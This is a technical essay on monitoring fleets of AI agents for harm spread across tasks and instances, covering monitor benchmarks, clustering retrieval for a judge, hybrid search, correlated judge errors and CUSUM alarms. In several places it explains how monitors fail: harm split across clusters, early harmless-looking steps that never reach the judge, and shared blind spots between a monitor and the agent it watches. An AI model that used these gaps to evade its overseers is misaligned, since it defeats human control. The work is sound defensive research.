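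Most tests of monitors count a flag as correct wherever it falls in a harmful transcript. Pramod and colleagues also asked whether the flag came at a useful moment, which they defined using three points in the transcript. The evidence onset *E* is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. The goal onset *O* is the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal. The execution onset *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ is the first tool call at or after *O*. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the harm window *W* = [*E*, *O*ₑₓₑ꜀]. An earlier flag interrupts an agent that has not done anything harmful yet, and a later one can't prevent the harm.

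In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for injections, where the agent reads the instruction and acts on it almost immediately.

The start of the window is a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose it for the split tasks without seeing where the overall goal was marked. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split tasks, and the researchers left those out of the recall and timing figures. When a model from another company independently labelled 40 transcripts, it picked exactly the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27 of them.

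The table gives the main results with Gemma as the monitor. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where a transcript's score is that of its highest-scoring message. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, and timing is the share of harmful transcripts whose first flag falls in the harm window. For both, false positives are again capped at 10%.

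| What the monitor read and judged | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | Timing | Injections: AUC | Recall | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; agent's action | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| Full history; intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 | none | none |
| Full history; agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| Extracts; agent's suspiciousness | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.900 |

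"None" means the monitor could not stay within the 10% limit. The monitor that judged intent flagged at least 63% of the harmless injection transcripts, because these also contain a malicious instruction, even though the agent ignored it.

On split tasks, the full-history monitor that judged intent had a higher AUC than the monitor with only the current message on all nine models that ran both, by 0.033 to 0.089. This benefit is consistent with the studies of long contexts, which found serious trouble at lengths much longer than the few dozen messages used here.

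Extraction did about as well as the full history on Gemma, which suggests that a few quotations can capture most of what matters in a short transcript. It did worse than the full history on Qwen3.6, where AUC for split tasks fell from 0.962 to 0.919 and recall fell from 0.946 to 0.859.

The results gave little reason to prefer the remaining configurations. Llama Guard 4 reached an AUC of up to 0.928 on the ordinary split tasks but only 0.80 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's AUC fell from 0.90 on split tasks to 0.63 on injections. With Gemma, the nine borrowed prompts scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on injections. The Oxford group also compared four of those prompts with versions that asked the monitor to reason at length before scoring. With Gemma, the longer reasoning multiplied the output by 49 to 80 and raised the AUC for split tasks by at most 0.036. With Qwen3.6, it multiplied the output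 by 38 to 113 and lowered the AUC slightly.

### Good scores with bad timing

The full-history monitor that judged intent had the highest AUC on split tasks in the table and the worst timing. This is possible because AUC doesn't depend on where in the transcript the monitor gives its highest score. If the agent first does something harmful at message 25 and the score peaks at message 3, the transcript still ranks above the harmless ones. Nearly all the badly timed flags on split tasks were early, and late flags occurred in at most 3% of harmful transcripts.

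Part of the explanation is that the intent monitor scored every message, including the user's, and often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. The window always starts with an agent message, so these flags received no credit. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on agent messages, the monitor's timing figure rose from 0.166 to 0.410.

Many of the other early flags were reasonable. The researchers examined 21 of them, from three monitors. Eighteen came while the agent was preparing for later harm, such as by drafting something it had not yet sent. Two came at steps that were already harmful, so the label had marked the harm too late. One was a plain mistake. An operator might want a warning during preparation, so the timing figures understate how useful these monitors are. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the figures by 0.14 to 0.27.

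The figures are also too generous because the researchers reported each monitor's results at the threshold that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand. When the researchers did so, using a separate set of harmless transcripts, timing scores on Gemma fell from 0.433 to 0.214 for the full-history monitor that judged actions, and from 0.495 to 0.378 for extraction. The monitor given only the current message stayed at 0.334. On Qwen3.6, all three scored between 0.36 and 0.40. A full history made it easier to identify harmful transcripts but did not reliably improve timing.

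A likely reason is that each request in a split task adds a little suspicion, so a monitor that has all of them can reach its threshold before the agent does any harm. An injection leaves little time for this, because the agent acts on it within a message or two.

A record of suspicion can count against an agent that behaved well, as the refusals show. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models, always because of something earlier. The intent monitor reacted to the refusal itself, scoring it at least 8 out of 10 on nearly every model. On Gemma, the extraction monitor gave refusals an average of 5.1, while the full-history monitor that judged actions gave 1.0. The extractor had quoted the agent's stated concern about harm, and the evaluator, which had no transcript, couldn't see that the agent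 had stopped. To avoid the same mistake, a ledger needs to record both the request and what the agent did about it.

All of these results come from single transcripts, so applying them to a monitor of many instances is an inference. Pramod and colleagues name harm spread across sessions as a natural next subject. The problem with early flags probably applies to such a monitor too, and may be worse, since a shared memory also collects suspicious-looking details from unrelated work. The good results for extraction are less certain to apply. The extractor in the benchmark could read everything up to the current message before choosing its quotations, whereas an extractor working on one of 1,000 transcripts would have to choose without seeing the other 999. None of the 17 configurations kept a rolling summary or a ledger, so the benchmark doesn't show how either would have compared.

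## Retrieving the past actions that matter

For the company with 1,000 instances, a monitor that stores one record per action has a million records after five days. The cross-instance judge can usefully read perhaps a few dozen of them, and the retrieval step chooses which ones. A record that never reaches the judge can't affect the verdict. In the survey case, a judge that gets the voucher table and the names file without the replies has little reason to object. Retrieving hundreds of records to be safe also has a drawback, because models overlook harmful actions more often in long inputs.

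### Online clustering, line by line

Brown and colleagues choose the records from their clusters. For the request that arrives at time *t*, their algorithm works as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads *x*ₜ, which is the new request together with its context so far, and gives it a suspicion score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns *x*ₜ into *e*ₜ, a list of *d* numbers.
3. The system already has *M*ₜ clusters, and cluster *j* has the centroid *c*ⱼ. The system calculates the dot product ⟨*e*ₜ, *c*ⱼ⟩ for every cluster and picks the cluster with the largest result. Call it cluster *i*.
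4. If ⟨*e*ₜ, *c*ᵢ⟩ is below a routing threshold *θ*, no existing cluster is close enough. The system opens a new one with *e*ₜ as its centroid and an empty list of records.
5. Otherwise the request joins cluster *i*, and the system updates the centroid *c*ᵢ.
6. The system adds the pair (*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ) to *B*ᵢ, the cluster's list of records, unless the list already contains a copy.
7. If the suspicion scores call for a review, the system takes the top *k* earlier records from *B*ᵢ and passes them to the cross-instance judge along with *x*ₜ. The judge allows or refuses the request.
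8. If they don't, the system allows the request.

The dot product of two vectors (lists of numbers) is the first number in one times the first number in the other, plus the second times the second, and so on. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The paper doesn't give a formula for updating the centroid. The usual choice is a running average, which replaces *c*ᵢ with (*n c*ᵢ + *e*ₜ) / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of requests already in the cluster. The system then rescales the result to length 1. A single request moves the centroid of a large cluster very little.

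The "top *k*" in step 7 are the records with the highest suspicion scores in the cluster, which may not be the ones most similar to the new request. This works well when the earlier steps looked slightly wrong at the time, but if an earlier step looked harmless, its record stays at the bottom of a busy cluster's list and the judge never reads it.

The judge receives each record's score, session identifier and shortened text. The identifier is important because the judge is instructed to treat signs from several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

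### A small example

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Embeddings of requests about databases point along the first axis, and those of requests about email point closer to the second. In real embeddings, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. Four instances, working for four accounts, send the requests below. The routing threshold *θ* is 0.9.

| Request | Score | Embedding | Dot product with *c*₁ | Dot product with *c*₂ | Result |
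|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tables in the customer database | 0.3 | (1, 0) | none yet | none yet | opens cluster 1 |
| 2. Write a welcome email | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | none yet | opens cluster 2 |
| 3. Copy the newest customer records to a file | 0.4 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | joins cluster 1 |
| 4. Email a customer file to an outside address | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.96 | joins cluster 2 |

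For request 3, the dot product with *c*₁ is 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96, which is above the threshold. The new centroid is the average of (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), which is (0.98, 0.14), or (0.99, 0.14) after rescaling. For request 4, the dot product with this new centroid is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.6 ≈ 0.88. The email cluster is closer, at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so request 4 joins that cluster.

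Cluster 2 is the wrong place for the fourth request. If the system now calls the judge, the only earlier record the judge gets from that cluster is the welcome email. The two database requests that would make the fourth request alarming are in cluster 1.

Brown and colleagues found this fault when six people spent two months looking for weaknesses in their monitor. One harmful effort could be spread over neighbouring clusters, which delayed its review. They changed the system to assign each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. If that set included every cluster with a dot product of at least 0.85 (an invented figure), request 4 would belong to both clusters. With *k* = 2, the judge would then read it beside requests 3 and 1, the two earlier records with the highest scores.

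### The cost of a search

Regrouping all *N* stored records for each new request takes on the order of *dN*² multiplications, according to Brown and colleagues. Comparing the request with every record takes *dN*, and comparing it only with the centroids takes *dM*ₜ, plus about *M*ₜ log *M*ₜ steps to sort the results.

A typical value of *d* is 1,024, the embedding size of the Amazon model that *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) uses in its baseline. With a million records, regrouping everything would take about 10¹⁵ multiplications, while checking every record takes about a billion. Checking 5,000 centroids takes about five million, 200 times fewer than checking every record, and sorting the results adds only about 60,000 steps.

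The saving depends on the number of clusters staying small. *Data Stream Clustering* (2020), a review of methods for grouping data as it arrives, describes the same kind of search through all clusters for each new item, with computation that rises in proportion to their number. In Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic, the monitor's memory use also grew in proportion to the number of clusters. If requests are so varied that one in ten starts a new cluster, a million records produce 100,000 clusters, and the saving falls from 200-fold to tenfold.

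A full search can also be practical, even at a billion multiplications per search. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for split-up requests to a chat model. The monitor stores its whole history in the memory of graphics processors and compares each new request with all of it. The company with 1,000 instances averages little more than two actions a second, so a full search of a million records for each action would take about 2.4 billion multiplications a second. One modern graphics processor can do trillions. A model provider with 10,000 requests a second and a billion records would need about 10¹⁶ multiplications a second, and at that scale the computation saved by avoiding a full search matters a great deal.

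Even where a full search is practical, clusters also give the monitor a place to collect suspicion scores from related requests, which a list of nearest records doesn't provide by itself.

### Indexes that return single records

Approximate nearest-neighbour indexes also avoid the full search. They find most of the stored vectors closest to a new one while checking only a small part of the collection. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs.

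An inverted file divides the collection into clusters and stores each cluster's vectors together. A search compares the new vector with every cluster's centroid, then scans the vectors in the few clusters with the closest centroids. If a million records form 1,000 equal clusters and the search scans ten of them, it compares the new vector with 1,000 centroids and 10,000 records. At 1,024 dimensions, that takes about 11 million multiplications.

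The other design, called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to a limited number of others. The bottom level of this network contains every vector, and each higher level contains a smaller random sample. A search starts at the top, moves from link to link towards the new vector, and drops a level when it can't get any closer. On the bottom level it follows several promising paths at once. Following more paths makes the search slower but more accurate.

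An inverted file uses centroids much as Brown and colleagues do, but only to speed up the search. It returns individual records in order of similarity, and ideally it would return the same ones however the records were clustered. In the system by Brown and colleagues, the clustering affects the verdict because it determines which scores the monitor adds together and which records compete for the *k* places. An operator could combine the two approaches, using an index to find similar records and separate groups to add up scores.

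These indexes do not guarantee that a search will find the nearest records. Their accuracy, also called recall, is the share of the true nearest records that a search returns, which differs from the share of harmful efforts that a monitor catches. Accuracy on ordinary queries may also be a poor guide to accuracy on unusual ones. In the comparison by Martinico and colleagues, only two systems reached 99% accuracy when the queries came from a different distribution than the stored vectors. Unusual actions matter most for monitoring, so operators should measure accuracy on those separately.

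A monitor also adds records constantly, so each new action requires an insertion as well as a query. To insert a vector into an HNSW index, the system first has to search for its neighbours. According to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on speeding up such insertions, most of the work occurs on the index's crowded bottom level.

### Merging, duplicates and expiry

A set of clusters deteriorates if the system only adds to it. One cause is the order in which requests arrive, which can leave two clusters covering the same subject. In the small example, the dot product of the two centroids rises from 0.60 at the start to 0.80 by the fourth request. Further requests between them could bring the centroids even closer, but the steps above would keep the clusters separate and the evidence split between them. Brown and colleagues therefore merge clusters when requests repeatedly fall into both.

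With 5,000 clusters, there are about 12.5 million pairs to consider. *Evolving Federated Density Peak Clustering with Shuffler-Based Anonymization* (2026) reduces a similar problem by checking two clusters only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. If the system looks at ten neighbours per cluster, at most 25,000 pairs remain. Merging too readily is also a problem, because a cluster that covers half the company's work will fill the judge's *k* places with unrelated records. Some methods can split a cluster whose contents have separated into distinct groups, as *Clustering Stream Data by Exploring the Evolution of Density Mountain* (2017) describes.

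Duplicates take up places in the judge's input that could go to other records. If an instance retries the same failed command fifty times and the command looks moderately suspicious, the top ten records may all be that command. Brown and colleagues remove copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the text. This catches only exact copies, because changing one character, such as a digit in a timestamp, produces a different hash.

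Checking for exact copies also misses near-duplicates in agent transcripts. In *TrajectoryDB*, a proposal for a database of agent transcripts, Zheng and Yang (2026) point out that each request to the model includes the conversation so far. The twentieth request in a session contains nearly everything in the nineteenth, but the two have different hashes, so the monitor could show the judge ten versions of one transcript. Storing only the newest message would avoid much of this, but in 80% of the sessions on the service that Zheng and Yang run, the earlier context also changed, for example because the agent replaced old messages with a summary. A simpler precaution is to allow each session only one or two of the *k* places.

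Some duplicates are themselves evidence, as with the forty orders for 400 euros, so the monitor should store the text once, with a count and a list of the instances, and use the count when it adds up money.

Expiry removes records that have been in the store too long. In an early version of the monitor by Brown and colleagues, ambiguous records stayed in the clusters and caused many false positives. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and limiting the judge to the top *k*, but their published algorithm doesn't remove records by age, so the store grows for as long as the monitor runs.

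Methods for grouping streams of data often reduce the weight of old clusters over time. In *Improved Multi-objective Data Stream Clustering with Time and Memory Optimization* (2022), the system multiplies each cluster's weight by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1 at every time step and deletes the cluster when its weight falls below a threshold. With *γ* = 0.9 per day, an idle cluster's weight falls from 1 to below 0.1 after 22 days. DenStream, an older method that *DenDrift* (2021) describes, reduces a cluster's weight only while the cluster stays unchanged, so the cluster for a subject that keeps coming up survives.

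These methods assume that recent data matters more, which is often false for a monitor. In a month of traffic that Zheng and Yang examined, requests from the same task could be hours or days apart, and a few sessions lasted weeks. They conclude that there is no natural cut-off after which a system can safely discard agent transcripts. A monitor that deleted everything after a day would lose the start of any task that ran longer.

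It would make sense to delete the large parts of a record sooner than the small ones. An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4,000 bytes at standard 32-bit precision, and the text may take far more. The account, folder and time might fit in 100 bytes, so a million entries would need about 100 megabytes. The monitor could delete texts and embeddings after a month and still connect a new action to older actions in the same folder.

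Deleting a record from an HNSW index is awkward because searches for other records may pass through it. According to *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026), such indexes commonly mark the record as deleted but leave it in place, which frees no space. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) considers removing the record and linking all its neighbours to one another. This preserves accuracy, but removing a record with 32 neighbours could require up to 496 new links.

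### Same folder, different subjects

All of this maintenance improves search by meaning, but the actions in some harmful efforts aren't similar in meaning. The three survey requests are about different subjects and have only a folder in common, so a better index would just return other charts, vouchers and phone lists faster.

Search by meaning can also group unrelated actions together. Suppose a software library has a security flaw, and forty developers on different teams ask their agents whether their own service is affected. The requests are almost identical, and each looks slightly suspicious because it mentions a vulnerability. The search puts all forty in one cluster, though the developers are doing separate and legitimate jobs.

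The table compares five search methods on these two cases. Graph distance is the number of links between two items in a provenance graph that includes folders.

| Search by | Three files in the survey folder | Forty developers checking one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | probably misses the connection | connects all forty |
| Keyword | finds "survey" in all three file paths, and in other surveys | connects all forty through the library's name |
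| Identifier | finds all three through the folder | connects only those who share a repository, account or other identifier |
| Time | finds them among roughly 2,000 other actions | connects those who ask at about the same time |
| Graph distance | finds each instance two links from the others | finds no short path if the services are separate |

The figure for time is based on the assumption that the 1,000 instances spread their 200,000 actions evenly over an eight-hour day, which puts about 2,000 actions in the five minutes of the survey log. Time is therefore more useful for narrowing another search than for finding records on its own.

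Graph distance can find indirect connections, such as when one instance reads a file that another copied from the survey folder. But it also counts any two instances that opened the same popular template as close. Keyword search has long handled a similar problem by giving rare words more weight than common ones. A monitor could weight resources the same way, using ln(*N* / *n*), where *N* is now the number of instances and *n* is the number that used the resource. With 1,000 instances, a folder that three of them used gets a weight of about 5.8, and a template that 900 used gets about 0.1.

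Another approach is to change what the embedding measures. Sun and colleagues found that steps of the same plan often have very little similarity in an ordinary embedding. They trained a second embedding model on goals split into pieces, teaching it to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together. They used harmless requests only as examples to keep far from the harmful groups, so the training didn't group harmless requests with each other. The monitor blocks a new request if its trained embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

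To protect people who share a topic, *TwinGate* first uses an ordinary embedding to compare each new request with earlier ones. A request that nearly repeats an earlier one gets the same verdict. This would probably benefit thirty-nine of the forty developers, provided the monitor had allowed the first request. But a saved verdict can become wrong as new evidence arrives. Zheng and Yang recommend recording the evidence and judging model behind each verdict, so that the system can reconsider it when either changes.

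Sun and colleagues caught fewer harmful goals when they required more matches. With false positives below 0.2%, they caught 77% when one close earlier request was enough, 73% when they required two and 51% when they required three. Apparently many pieces were close to only one or two others. The test used questions to a chat model, and the same three models split up the goals for training and testing. The trained embedding may therefore do less well on agents' actions, or on goals that someone else has split up. It also needs examples of harmful goals to learn from, and these are unlikely to include the survey case, where nobody intended harm.

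### Combining several kinds of search

A monitor should use several kinds of search, since each misses something. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), a paper on how agents search, notes that keyword search needs no embedding model or index, while search by meaning handles paraphrases better. It calls a combination of the two "hybrid retrieval".

Whether keyword search or search by meaning works better depends on the material. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compared them on four public datasets, each with 10,000 documents and 1,000 queries. For each query, a method scored 1 if it ranked the right document first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and 0 if the document ranked below tenth. For finding code from a plain-language description, search by meaning averaged 0.914 and keyword search 0.290. For science questions, keyword search averaged 0.815 and search by meaning 0.614. The differences on the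 other two datasets were smaller, and each method did better on one of them.

This small study tested one search engine of each kind. It didn't split long texts into pieces, which put search by meaning at a disadvantage, and it didn't test the two kinds combined. None of the datasets contained agent logs, which have both file paths, where an exact match is valuable, and free text, where it often isn't. The results are therefore a reason to test both kinds of search on the operator's own records.

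The monitor then has to combine the lists. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a record 1/(60 + *r*) points for being in place *r* on a list and adds up its points across the lists. This suits a library catalogue, where agreement between two searches is a good sign, but it can harm a monitor by ranking a mediocre match on two lists above the top match on one. The write that saved the survey replies might be first on the list for the folder and absent from the list for meaning, which gives it 1/61, or about 0.016. A record in 50th place on both lists would rank above it with 2/110, or about 0.018.

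Reserving places for each search would avoid this. If the judge can read twelve records, the monitor might give it four that share a resource with the new action, four with similar content and four from the same account or parent. The judge would then get the replies file because of the shared folder, even though the file's content has nothing to do with vouchers.

Some vector databases also let the operator limit a similarity search to records with a given label, such as a folder or account. This is efficient if the labels are reliable, but the search skips any record whose label is wrong or missing, however similar it is.

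### Letting the judge ask for more

All of these methods choose the records before the judge has read anything. An investigator would normally read a few records first, then decide what to look for next, and several recent systems for analysing agent logs work this way.

*SAFARI*, a method for finding the cause of an agent's failure, gives a language model tools to search and read parts of a transcript, and a short-term memory for what it has found. The model doesn't have to load the whole transcript. A judge with similar tools could read the voucher table, notice the staff numbers, and search the folder for other files with the same column, without anyone having planned that search. Transluce's *search and clustering* documents an earlier workflow in Docent, the organisation's tool for examining agent runs. Users described a behaviour in words, and a model searched for it and grouped the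 results. Transluce now recommends having a coding agent write a plan for the analysis instead.

Tools that look for general patterns need some adjustment before a monitor can use them. *TraceDance* (2026) had a model write two short phrases for each of 20,000 agent sessions, one for the field and one for the type of task, then sorted the fields into 20 groups and the tasks into another 20. This is a good way to learn what people use agents for, but the groups average 1,000 sessions each, so they are far too coarse for choosing twelve records. A short phrase about the task would also probably omit the name of the folder.

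*Insights Generator* (2026) uses agents to test hypotheses against a whole collection of transcripts. Each piece of evidence must include a transcript identifier and an exact quotation, which would also help a person check a monitor's alarm. The agents' instructions forbid them to generalise from fewer than 20 transcripts in a comparison. That minimum is sensible for claims about how agents usually behave, but a monitor that applied it would never report the survey case, which consists of only three transcripts.

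Few of these methods work while agents are still running. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies, nine of which mainly concerned detecting abnormal behaviour. Four of the nine could give a result before the agent had finished, and only one of those four used explicit relations between agents, tasks or events. When a judge directs its own searches, they also take longer, because it has to read each result before choosing the next search. An operator could reserve these searches for the few requests that already look suspicious after the first retrieval, and hold those requests until the judge has finished.

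## Adding weak signals up to an alarm

An operator who calls the cross-instance judge only for suspicious groups of records needs a rule for deciding when a group is suspicious enough. The rule must work even when no single record would justify an alarm, without raising one for every busy group.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that, of every million groups of related actions in a company, about one belongs to a harmful effort. Before the monitor reads anything, the odds of harm for a given group are one to a million. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading a piece of evidence:

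odds after = odds before × P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If 30% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones get a suspicion score above 0.4, such a score has a likelihood ratio of 3. One such score raises the odds to three in a million, which is too low to act on. But the ratios of independent signals multiply, and 3¹³ is 1,594,323, so thirteen such signals bring the odds to about 1.6 to 1. This is a probability of 61%, compared with 35% after twelve signals.

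Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds. Each signal adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and a group needs a total of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 to reach even odds. Averaging the scores would hide the accumulation, since thirteen scores of 0.5 have the same average as one. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), a paper on scoring multi-turn conversations, notes that security software also adds instead of averaging, with each anomaly raising a running risk score.

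A monitor that counts only the suspicious actions, as the calculation above does, will greatly overestimate the danger, because low scores are evidence against harm. In this example a score of 0.4 or less has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78, with a logarithm of −0.25. If only 30% of harmful actions score above 0.4, thirteen high scores will typically come with about thirty low ones, which bring the odds down to about 1 in 1,200. On average a harmful action adds 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.154 to the log odds, so a harmful effort needs about 90 actions to reach even odds.

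A suspicion score also has to be converted into a likelihood ratio. On the ten-point scale that Pramod and colleagues used, a 6 is evidence of harm only to the extent that harmful actions get a 6 more often than harmless ones. The operator can measure how often harmless actions get a 6 on ordinary traffic, but harmful examples are rare and come mostly from tests. An error in the ratio can greatly change the result. If the true ratio is 2 instead of 3, thirteen signals leave the odds at about 1 in 120.

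### Signals from copies of one model

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent both when the group is harmful and when it is harmless. Signals from copies of one model doing similar tasks often aren't. Suppose thirteen instances each test a login page, and their shared model tends to call this "trying credentials". The monitor gives all thirteen a score of 0.5 because of that phrase. Since either every transcript contains the phrase or none does, the thirteen scores count as only one signal, and the odds that the group is harmful are three in a million instead of 1.6 to 1.

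The monitor has habits of its own, which add to the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. They used ten judges, made from five open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

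*n*ₑff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For ten judges it gives about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. Adding judges has little effect, because *n*ₑff cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, about 2.6 here.

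Stronger models didn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was lower, at 0.36 to 0.39, for two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds, even though those judges are closer to being copies of each other.

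In these studies several models judge one item, but a monitor with memory usually has one model judge several transcripts, so the figures don't carry over directly. Still, I see little reason to expect one model's errors on thirteen near-identical transcripts to be less correlated. With *ρ* = 0.2, thirteen signals count as about 3.8 independent ones, and the odds reach only about 1 in 15,000. At that correlation, no number of signals can count as more than five independent ones, which would leave the odds at about 1 in 4,000. These estimates are rough, because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the product of likelihood ratios.

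Clever weighting is unlikely to help much, since the established methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, even when given the correct answers. Adding a different kind of judge did more. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, though the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges (91.5% against 93.3%). For a monitor, a score from an unrelated model or a logged fact such as a shared folder would probably add more information than another score from the same model. The operator can also count one signal per prompt template instead of one per instance.

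Low scores can be just as dependent on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, and tend to overrate weaker models from their own family. If a monitor is closely related to the agent, thirteen reassuring scores may all come from one blind spot that the two share.

### Wald's test and Page's CUSUM

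Bayes' rule doesn't include a criterion for when to stop collecting evidence. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that adds up log-likelihood ratios as observations arrive and stops when the total crosses one of two limits. If *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and *β* the acceptable chance of a miss, the limits are approximately ln((1 − *β*)/*α*) and ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)). With *α* = 1% and *β* = 10%, they are 4.5 and −2.3.

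In the example above, a suspicious action adds 1.10 and an ordinary one subtracts 0.25. The test would end with an alarm after five suspicious actions in a row, or with a verdict of harmless after ten ordinary ones in a row. The monitor keeps watching until the total reaches either limit. These limits would be far too loose for rare harm, because a total of 4.5 multiplies the odds by 90, which turns one in a million into only 90 in a million.

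Wald's test also assumes that the whole series is either harmful or harmless. An account may do ordinary work for a month before anything harmful starts, and the test will have ended well before then. Letting the monitor keep adding doesn't solve this. In the example, a harmless action subtracts 0.12 on average, so 1,000 of them take the total to about −116. It would then take about 750 harmful actions to get back to zero.

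E. S. Page published a solution in 1954 for factories that wanted to notice when a machine started producing faulty parts. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that an earlier method, by Walter Shewhart, raised an alarm only when the latest measurement fell outside set limits. It ignored all previous measurements, so it was slow to catch small changes. Page's method, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

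*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio of observation *t*), with *S*₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. The table follows fourteen actions in one cluster, where harm starts at action 7.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.4? | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
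| *S*ₜ | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 4.74 |

The suspicious score at action 1 has no lasting effect, because five ordinary actions bring the total back to zero. With *h* = 4, the alarm comes at action 14, the eighth harmful action. With *h* = 3, it would come at action 10, but a lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

Halme and Koivunen give the mathematics of this trade-off between false alarms and delay. If nothing harmful ever happens, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ, so *h* = 4 guarantees an average of only about 55. If the operator requires an average of at least *γ* observations between false alarms, no method can have a worst-case average delay much below ln *γ* / *I*, where *I* is the average amount that a harmful observation adds (0.154 in the example). CUSUM approaches this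 limit as *γ* grows.

For *γ* = 10,000, the operator sets *h* to 9.2 and waits about 60 harmful actions for an alarm. For *γ* = 1,000,000, *h* is 13.8 and the wait is about 90. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold therefore makes the wait only 50% longer. Better scores shorten the wait far more than a lower threshold does. If 60% of harmful actions, rather than 30%, scored above 0.4, *I* would be 0.75, and the wait at the higher threshold would fall from 90 actions to about 18.

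All these figures assume that the observations are independent and the likelihood ratios are correct. If one habit of phrasing raises many scores together, harmless series will reach the threshold sooner than *e*ʰ implies.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually leads a chat model towards a harmful answer. A small trained model gives each turn a risk score *r*, which the system converts to log-odds, ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The system then subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to the running total. On the main benchmark, the full system flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations and warned an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied. Without CUSUM, recall rose from 88.7% to 93.8% and the warning came earlier, at 1.49 turns, but the system flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations.

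One would expect this trade-off, though conversations on this benchmark average only about five turns and each has its own total. A monitor that watches many instances would need a separate total for each cluster, account or folder, because a single company-wide total would hide a few harmful actions among thousands of ordinary ones.

### The rule that calls the judge

Brown and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their system calls the judge only if the *k* highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold and at least *k* earlier records score above a minimum.

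Suppose *k* is 5, the sum must come to at least 3, and the minimum is 0.5. A cluster whose five highest scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 has a sum of 3.1, but only three records reach the minimum, so the system doesn't call the judge. Five scores of 0.62 have the same sum and do lead to a review. The minimum prevents one or two very high scores from making up for a lack of other evidence. (A single request that scores high enough goes to the judge anyway, under a separate condition.)

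The rule is easy to run because it works directly on scores, so nobody has to estimate how often harmful actions get each score. It also ignores the order of the records, which helps against slow efforts because five suspicious actions spread over a month count as much as five in an hour. A CUSUM total would probably return to zero between actions that far apart.

The top-*k* sum can only rise, unless the system deletes records. Ordinary requests lower a CUSUM total but don't change the five highest scores. Once a cluster qualifies, the published algorithm would call the judge for every later request in that cluster. An operator could avoid this by requiring new evidence before each repeat review, much as one resets a CUSUM total after an alarm.

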